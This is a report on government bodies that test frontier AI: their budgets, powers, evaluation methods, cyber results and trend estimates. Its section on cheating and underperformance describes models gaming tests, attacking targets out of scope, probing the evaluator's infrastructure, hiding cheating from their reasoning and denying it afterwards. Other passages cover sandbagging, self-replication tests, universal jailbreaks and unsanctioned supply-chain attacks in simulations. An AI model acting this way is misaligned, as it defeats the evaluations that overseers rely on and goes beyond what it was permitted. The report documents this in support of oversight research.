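# Government units that monitor frontier AI: what they publish and how far they rely on outside forecasters

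## The government bodies that watch frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, currently the models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023 several governments have set up monitoring units, which are state bodies, or teams within them, that track what these systems can do and what risks they bring. Governments needed these units because the companies that build frontier models know far more about them than any ministry does, the models change every few months, and officials can learn almost nothing from ordinary industrial statistics about whether a new model can, for example, break into a computer network unaided.

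Britain and the United States both announced testing institutes in November 2023, around the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union followed with an office that has legal powers. Older bodies, which had advised ministers and parliaments on science for decades, also began to cover AI. All these bodies differ greatly in funding, legal powers and access to the models, which largely determines what kind of evidence each can produce.

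### Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it in February 2025, placing more weight on crime and national security. AISI says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024. It also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. Its senior staff come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Oxford and the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

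AISI mainly runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For example, testers might give a model a simulated office network with a known weakness, tell it to break in, and count how many of ten attempts succeed. In its first few months, AISI began testing models before developers released them, which is called pre-deployment testing. No British law obliges a developer to hand over a model. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it added a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. The institute therefore depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines, though a company that withdrew would be expected to explain why.

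AISI publishes dozens of technical posts and papers a year, on subjects including cyber-attacks, biology, persuasion and the oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together results from two years of tests. The institute's Strategic Awareness team looks at AI's wider direction.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) is part of the same department. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser heads it, and it advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet on subjects ranging from pandemics to flooding. Rather than testing models, it writes scenarios and does horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter to policy later. Its best-known work on frontier AI, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, came out in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit.

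### The United States

The American unit has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Within two weeks the press was calling the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), very probably because of the order. Nearly all of the centre's published work uses the name CAISI, so that name remains more convenient.

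NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's current mandate. The centre is industry's main point of contact in the federal government. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors. Unlike AISI, it is also charged with representing American interests abroad against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome.

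CAISI's access to models depends on those agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, and by the end of that year the British and American institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in the spring of 2026. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the new agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards, and joint research. The article also reports that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives. Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials from across government could take part in the tests, including in classified settings. It also quoted Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, who wanted CAISI to publish what it tests for as well as whom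 it tests with. His request was fair, but NIST took even its own announcement of the agreements off its website.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, puts the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

### The European Union and the parliaments

The European Commission created its AI Office in January 2024. The office is the only body described here that can compel a developer to do anything. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission, acting through the office, can demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, and order a provider to restrict a model or take it off the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The providers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the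 Commission's powers to enforce them only began in August 2026, so there is very little record yet of how it uses them. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office and can send it a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a particular model.

Parliamentary science offices write short, neutral reviews for legislators who must vote on subjects they have no time to study. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, is typical. These offices have no privileged access to models and little computing power of their own, and they work from published research and interviews with experts. This makes them slower than a testing institute, but it also means they don't depend on any company's cooperation.

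| Body | Founded | Parent | Legal powers over developers | Access to models | Latest budget or staff | Main publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023; present name February 2025 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None | Voluntary, often before release | £66m a year and over 100 technical staff, by UK AISI's own figures | Model evaluations, research papers, *Frontier AI Trends Report* |
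| UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) | 2007; the chief adviser's post dates from 1964 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None | None of its own | AI shares its staff with every other science topic | Scenario and foresight reports |
| US CAISI (now CAISSI) | November 2023; CAISI from June 2025 | NIST, Commerce Department | None | Voluntary agreements, partly for classified tests | $10m a year, according to ABC News | Model assessments, guidance on evaluation |
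| EU AI Office, with its scientific panel | January 2024 | European Commission | Documents, evaluations, restrictions, fines | Can demand it by law | Over 125 staff in 2025, many of them on industrial policy and funding; panel of up to 60 | Guidelines, code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| Parliamentary science offices | Mostly since the 1980s | The legislature | None | Public access only | Small; varies by country | Briefings and technology assessments |

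### What happened to CAISI in 2026

CAISI kept its formal mandate through the year but lost its position in the government, a decline that began well before the autumn. On 2 June Trump signed an order on frontier models and cybersecurity, under which developers may offer the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and that the final text rules out reading the order as a licensing scheme. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency design the framework and a classified set of cyber tests that determine which models count as "covered". They consult officials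 including the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished the framework in August but had still not released it in September. CAISI has some role in it, but outsiders cannot tell how large.

President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It will reach out to consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton leads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence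 Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that it has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a federal role. If that period began with the announcement, it ends in early February 2027. The group will also review how the government learns of AI-related breaches and hacks. Its work is policy coordination, and the published accounts do not give it a laboratory or testing programme that would replace CAISI's.

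A change in who supervises the centre's staff probably matters more. On 12 October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which carried the story, names their new superiors as Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political staff could alter or mute its findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre, which has only $10 million a year, more money and attention.

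The centre also lacks a permanent director. It lost one within days of his hiring in April and the next after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The Associated Press also reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. The claim that it has stopped publishing is slightly too strong, because in mid-November NIST was listing new guidance from the centre on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing. That guidance does not report findings about a named model, however. The newest model assessments that NIST and AISI list, of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both still carry the name CAISI.

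The centre also has no visible part in checking the voluntary safety accord that six companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. CAISI can still test models under its own agreements, but the public has less and less chance to see the results.

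### Institutes elsewhere and their network

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia also have institutes, mostly smaller than the British one and with varied interests. Japan AISI, for instance, has written a framework for responding to AI incidents. It assumes that some incidents will happen and grades systems on whether operators can see what went wrong and contain it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as a network of AI "safety institutes", a phrase since dropped from its name. The members compare methods and have run joint tests of AI agents. In February 2026 they published a list of agreed practices and open questions in automated evaluation,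 and they met again in Seoul that July. The network has no binding authority. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states openly that the American side takes part to advance US interests and to "counter authoritarian influence". The British AISI has also built bilateral ties, most recently with Australia and Germany.

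### The outside forecasting groups

Much of what governments know about the speed of AI progress comes from organisations outside government. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, collects data on computing power, training costs and model performance, and fits trends to them. In 2024, AISI paid it for research on how soon AI might automate AI research.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests how well AI agents handle long tasks. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours. Its 80% horizon will be shorter because it requires a higher success rate. The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double. If the best model's horizon goes from two hours in January to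 four hours in May, the doubling time is four months. AISI now applies the same idea to its own cyber tests and finds that the length of task models can complete doubles every few months.

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people put probabilities on future events and the site combines their answers. A forecast is a statement about the future with a date and a probability or range, for example "a 30% chance that an AI model passes this examination by the end of 2027". Anyone can score that forecast once 2027 is over. The Forecasting Research Institute, which grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on prediction, surveys subject experts and "superforecasters", people whose past forecasts scored unusually well, and compares their answers. RAND, the American policy research organisation, runs a programme that asks a crowd of forecasters questions of interest to policymakers.

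The AI Futures Project is a small non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might surpass people within a few years. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, given without a probability. A simpler one would be a page describing a 2030 in which cheap AI agents do most office work and one company owns the best of them. That page might be very useful to a minister who wants to know whether the tax system would cope, but nobody can mark it right or wrong as they could the examination forecast. The group also publishes forecasts with dates and probabilities, and readers often confuse these with its scenarios.

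The official bodies use seven kinds of evidence: tests of individual models, trends fitted to the test results, observation of AI in use, expert judgement and scenarios, legal alerts, research reviews for parliaments, and studies they commission from outside.

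## Government tests of individual models

Testing a model directly gives a government evidence that doesn't rely on the developer's claims. But the result depends heavily on how the institute sets up the test, and two institutes can test the same model in the same month and rank it differently.

### How an institute builds a test

Testing starts with a risk and an idea of how the harm would happen. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, says the institute looks first for the risks that could do the most harm, and favours those where government has special expertise, such as national security. For cyber-attacks, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* says the institute works out dangerous scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies, then lists the skills a model would need to carry them out. For example, a criminal gang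 might have bought one employee's password and want the company's customer database. The gang would have to map the network, find a badly configured machine, steal an administrator's credentials and use them elsewhere. AISI can write a test for each of those skills.

AISI also hoped to set "capability thresholds" in advance, meaning test results that would count as dangerous and trigger some action. Its published 2026 assessments of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview contain no such threshold, so readers have to decide for themselves how alarming a score is.

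Most cyber tasks follow a format called capture the flag. The testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a target system and tell the model little more than where the system is. The model succeeds if it returns the flag. When Britain tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, it used 47 of these tasks. It took 15 from a public competition and had experts write the other 32 privately, partly because a model may have seen the solutions to public tasks during training. Reviewers rated the tasks by the skill they require, from "technical non-expert" (such as a software engineer with little security knowledge) through "apprentice" (one to three years in the job) and "practitioner" (three to ten years) to "expert". A cyber range is a bigger exercise in which the model has to cross a whole simulated network.

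Capture the flag doesn't suit every risk, so AISI also uses open-ended questions, red teaming (in which specialists probe a model by hand), and uplift studies, which compare people using an AI model with people who have only internet search. In 2024 it described three tiers of effort. Automated tests take a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two on manual work. Full red teaming and uplift studies take several weeks, which is a long time for a company about to launch a product.

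Testers also need to compare a model's score with human performance. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its main cyber suite and relies on experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The American testers of o1 instead used the time taken by the first human team to solve each challenge in a competition, which they admitted is a noisy measure.

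Next the testers turn the model into an agent. Their software sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter and a program for taking apart compiled code. The model replies with a command, and the software runs it on an isolated machine and sends back the output, along with the record of everything so far. This repeats until the model succeeds or reaches the testers' limit on messages or tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). The staff tune the instructions and tools on separate practice tasks so that the tuning doesn't inflate the score on the real ones.

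In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that scores on several benchmarks kept rising well past the compute budgets that evaluators usually allow. They recommend publishing performance at a range of budgets, along with the rules of the test.

A model's answers vary somewhat between attempts, so the testers run each task several times. They can report the average success rate per attempt, or the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in, say, ten attempts (pass@10). Pass@10 is always at least as high as the average. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Pass@10 better indicates what a patient attacker could get out of a model, provided that the attacker can fail without consequences.

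Grading is simple when the task is to find a flag. For open-ended questions, another AI model marks the answers against a rubric that experts wrote, and AISI checks its marks against human ones. Staff also read transcripts, the full logs of what the tested model wrote and did, to see how it reached its answer.

techUK (2024), a British technology trade body, reported that AISI would publish only selected results and keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. AISI has since done so, and its research agenda leaves out its work on "dual-use science", its term for research that could help with weapons as well as medicine. AISI also rejects the use of its tests as endorsements, writing in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that the results are not "government safety certificates".

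### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

AISI published its best-known assessment of a single model after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The harder test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues write that the model earns credit for each step it completes, but the only feedback it gets during the run is whether it has completed all 32.

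Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had come out two months earlier and averaged 16.

Three successes in ten attempts give an estimated success rate of 30%, but with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.7% to 65%. If the model's true success rate were 6.7%, the chance of three or more successes in ten would be about 1 in 40, as would the chance of three or fewer if the true rate were 65%. The interval therefore includes rates at which the model would usually fail and rates at which it would usually succeed. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, it would narrow to about 21–40%.

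In May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved at one point in the model's development) and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table gives all the results on The Last Ones, with exact 95% intervals.

| Model | Reported | Attempts that finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
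| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The intervals overlap almost everywhere. The newer checkpoint finished twice as often as the first, but even if both were equally likely to finish, nine successes in twenty attempts would split 6–3 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. The finished attempts alone don't establish even the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The average number of steps and the capture-the-flag scores are better evidence for it, because they reflect much more of what the models did.

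The newer checkpoint probably was stronger, because it also finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way to those systems, so AISI learned little from its failure about industrial attacks.

Even three successes show that the model can do this, which may be what matters most to a security official. At the success rate at the bottom of the interval, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about an even chance of getting through at least once, assuming nobody noticed the failed attempts. The interval covers only chance variation between attempts on one simulated network, The Last Ones, so a hundred more runs on it would not show how the model would do on a different network.

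To use its test runs more efficiently, AISI released a tool called optstop in 2026, which keeps running a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

### The joint tests of 2024, and what followed

The British and American institutes published reports on two joint pre-deployment tests. The report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's release, and the report on o1 came out on 18 December, two weeks after release. OpenAI had seen the institutes' initial findings before it released o1. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared methods and findings.

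The o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers biology, cyber-attacks, and software and AI development. US AISI gave o1 ten attempts at each of the 40 public challenges in Cybench, a set compiled by Stanford researchers. o1 solved 45% of them at least once, and the best older model tested solved 35%, each with a standard error of about eight percentage points. o1 solved every challenge that any of the older models solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the transcripts and commented on how realistic the tasks were.

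The British team, using its own tasks, found o1 slightly behind the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the non-expert level, o1 solved 79% of tasks at least once, against 90% for Claude. At the apprentice level, Claude solved 46%, while the institutes report o1's score as 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. The lower figure is probably right, because it appears several times. There were only 13 apprentice tasks, so the two figures differ by about one task. The British team considered the difference between the models to be within the margin of error.

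One institute found o1 ahead, and the other found it level or slightly behind. The results differed because the institutes used different tasks, not because either made a mistake. The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools, which both teams had to work around during a short period of access. They wrote that a model better tuned for tool use might do better, and that longer tests with more resources would give clearer conclusions. In biology, the American institute reported that o1 without tools scored below human experts in every category except reading tables in research papers. The British institute published nothing on biology "at this time".

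These reports remain the most detailed public record of American pre-deployment testing. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards for testing. But the assessments of named models that NIST lists from after the o1 report are all of Chinese systems, mostly from the company DeepSeek. The other publications it lists from that period are mostly guidance on how to measure AI, such as a document on the statistics of model evaluations.

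The British institute has published much more about American models on its own, mainly on cyber-attacks. Its work on biology is more visible than it was in 2024. In October 2026 it published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. Even so, anyone who judges the danger of frontier AI from AISI's published results will find a lot about hacking and rather little about biology, partly because of what the institute thinks is safe to publish.

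### What a score leaves out

A test covers one version of a model under one set of conditions, which often differ from those customers get. To find out what a model can do at full strength, AISI has switched on internet access for its cyber ranges and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous requests. That makes sense for a security agency, since determined attackers may find ways around the filters, but it makes a high score weak evidence of what an ordinary subscriber could do with the product. The set-up also carries risks. In 2026 AISI reported that agents under test had acted against real people and organisations.

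The simulated networks are also easier to attack than real ones. In The Last Ones, nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it access to the network. It said that it could not be sure about well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also argues that tests need active defenders, and suggests that capture-the-flag tasks may be nearly too easy to be useful. It describes one model picking up where a different model had left off in a system that had already been broken into, which saved time and money. A test of a single model would miss this.

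The test can't show how much harm would follow from a high score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* discusses the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a reasonable objection to predicting catastrophe from a benchmark, but it doesn't contradict AISI's narrower claim, because a model could easily be able to break into poorly maintained networks without anyone having used it to cause a disaster within a few months.

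Access is also voluntary in Britain and the United States, so the developer can influence which version the testers see and for how long. AISI learned about the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint because it received one. If a developer improves a model and doesn't give the testers the new version, the government's result is out of date.

### Cheating and underperformance

In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in its tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that is out of scope or that the rules forbid. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and AISI doesn't assume that they meant to deceive anyone. AISI staff had another AI model search the logs of its cyber tests for attempts to cheat. They revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified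 by hand, to estimate how many it missed.

Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). These are lower bounds, since the monitor may miss cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI suspects that a developer's training methods matter more than ability. Common attempts included searching the internet for the solution, attacking machines that were not the target, and probing the testing software for the answer. In one badly configured test that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have worked against weaker systems.

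When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning was not enough either, because many cheated without mentioning it there, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and took it anyway.

Cheating matters for all the scores above, because a model that finds the answer online can look like a skilled hacker. AISI says that its staff review transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes and that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated the results. Reviewers can still miss cheating, however. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating significantly affected the results.

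CAISI, the American unit, had found much the same thing earlier. In December 2025 it reported that it had searched the logs of its past agent tests and found models that had come across the solutions, or had satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task properly. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that there were far too many logs for staff to read, so AI reviewers scored the transcripts against a list of known tricks, and people checked each case of successful cheating that the AI reviewers reported. In the same month, the British government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". That statement referred to early signs of autonomy, but it now looks too reassuring.

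CAISI recommends that other evaluators review transcripts, close loopholes in the tasks, and spell out what an agent may and may not do. Clear rules remove honest misunderstandings and make the remaining violations easier to identify. In 2026 CAISI followed up with *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, on better tools for reading logs. AISI released Transect, an open-source tool for the same purpose, and has begun to test for misbehaviour directly. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which reach a target through software it relies on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

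Errors that understate a model's ability are harder to catch. Usually a model underperforms because the testers gave it poor instructions or too small a budget. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate can't show how much better the model would have done with a better set-up. A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tested ten methods of detecting this in an "auditing game", in which one team hides the behaviour in some models and another looks for it. To hold back only during tests, a model would have to recognise them. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent running inside one of its isolated test environments had, despite precautions, worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its staff and a timeline of some of its research.

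## Trends fitted to government test results

An institute that gives the same tasks to each new model for two years can measure how fast scores are rising. That rate is probably more useful than any single score to a government that needs a year to pass a law. AISI has published the main official work of this kind, first in a broad report and then in a series of estimates for cyber-attacks.

AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025. Until then, it had mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists informing policy and guiding work with developers among the report's intended uses. The report draws on tests of more than 30 systems and covers language models released between 2022 and October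 2025. AISI doesn't label the models in its charts, so outsiders can't check individual points against other people's tests of the same model.

### How AISI drew the trend lines

The report uses capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges, question sets, red teaming, studies with human participants, and "long-form tasks", in which a model writes something like a full set of laboratory instructions.

Unless it notes otherwise, AISI ran each task ten times per model and averaged the success rates over all the tasks. It calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the task success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.08, or eight percentage points. To reduce it substantially, AISI would need more tasks. Running each task a hundred times instead of ten would barely help, since most of the spread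 comes from some tasks being much harder than others.

Many of the charts show a best-so-far line, which steps up when a model beats every earlier one and otherwise stays flat, so it leaves out disappointing releases. The line also runs slightly high, because the top score among several noisy ones is often high partly by luck. If five equally good models take the same test, the best of the five scores will usually overstate what any of them can do.

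AISI plots each model at its original release date, but for some models from before 2025 it tested a later version. This has the opposite effect, because it makes those older models look better than they were when they came out and the rise since then look slower than it was.

### What the report found

| Area | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% success in early 2024 | 50% in 2025 |
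| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Self-replication tests | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% for two models by summer 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions, relative to PhD-level experts | About 40% below in 2022 | Up to 60% above in 2025 |
| Expert time needed to jailbreak a leading model (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

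The cyber and software results are the easiest to interpret because they are success rates on fixed sets of tasks. Models were still poor at long attacks. On one cyber range with nine flags, AISI showed results for the first three, and models had low success rates on the second and third even when AISI tested each flag separately.

The biology figure is less dramatic than it sounds because the experts' scores were low. AISI wrote over 280 questions each for biology and chemistry, and made them so hard that the experts scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model that does 60% better than the biology experts therefore scores about 61%, which is far above their score but not near-perfect. On questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that, or about 83%.

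AISI also studied people, because a model that can answer questions may not be able to help someone in a laboratory. It asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (odds of 1 to 4), the success rate with models would be about 54%. AISI checked some AI-written protocols in a laboratory. Models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to put them together in the right order.

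The self-replication tests measure whether a model could copy itself to other computers. They use 11 of the 20 tasks in AISI's RepliBench, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing an identity check at a financial service. The best models did well at getting money and computing power, but worse at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. A real attempt would require all these steps in sequence, without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time, and the real steps are harder than AISI's simplified versions. The rise from 5% to 60% therefore shows a large improvement on individual steps, but it is much weaker evidence that a model could replicate itself from start to finish.

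The 40-fold rise in jailbreak effort comes from AISI's comparison of two models in one of the best-defended areas, and two models can't establish a trend. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. For other models and other kinds of request, basic public jailbreaks still worked. AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests, for every system it tested. It also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation). Developers who put more effort into defences got better defences.

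AISI plotted its persuasion results against the computing power used in training rather than time. Conversations with larger models changed people's political views more. But training a model specifically to persuade made more difference than size, so a small open model could rival a much larger one. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

The report also includes outside data, for instance on how many months open models trail closed ones. AISI warns that the report "should not be read as a forecast", but also calls it "plausible", without giving a date or probability, that the trend will lead to artificial general intelligence in the coming years.

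AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but by late November 2026 it had not listed a second one among its publications. The most important updates have come in separate posts, and only the posts about cyber-attacks update a doubling time.

### How to fit a doubling time

The fit has two stages. The first estimates each model's time horizon, using a method that AISI took from METR. Models usually succeed more often on short tasks, so the analyst fits a smooth curve of success rate against task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

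Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time task length doubles. If the odds are 4 to 1 (80%) at 30 minutes, they are 2 to 1 (67%) at one hour and even (50%) at two hours. The model then has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and a 50% horizon of two hours. If later models have the same curve, shifted towards longer tasks, both horizons double at the same rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for both.

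The second stage fits a line through the horizons of the best models over time. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate follows a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. After t months, the horizon is H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D), where H₀ is the starting horizon and D is the doubling time in months. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂H(t) = log₂H₀ + t/D, so the slope of the line is 1/D. Real results don't fall exactly on a line, so the analyst picks the line that passes closest to them.

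Small differences in D make large differences to the result. Starting from one hour:

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 hours | 34 hours |

At the slower rate, the models would go from an hour's work to a full working day in two years. At the faster rate, they would reach most of a working week in the same time. These calculations are not predictions, because they assume that the doubling will continue and the fit does not explain why it should.

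### AISI's cyber estimates

In the Trends Report, AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months and called that figure an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter.

In February 2026 AISI made a new internal estimate, published that May, that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That was when the first "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. AISI described this as an acceleration. Growth probably did speed up, but the two figures also seem to cover different periods. The earlier eight-month figure goes with a series that starts in early 2023, while the newer one leaves out the slower early years.

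Work by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, shows how much the starting date can affect an estimated doubling time. The firm applied METR's method to cyber-attacks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the resulting doubling time as 9.8 months when the series starts in 2019 and 5.7 months when it starts in 2024. The longer period includes the shorter one, so 9.8 months is not the pre-2024 rate. The two groups agree that progress has been faster since 2024 than over the longer run. AISI also recalculated METR's figures for software tasks and got a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

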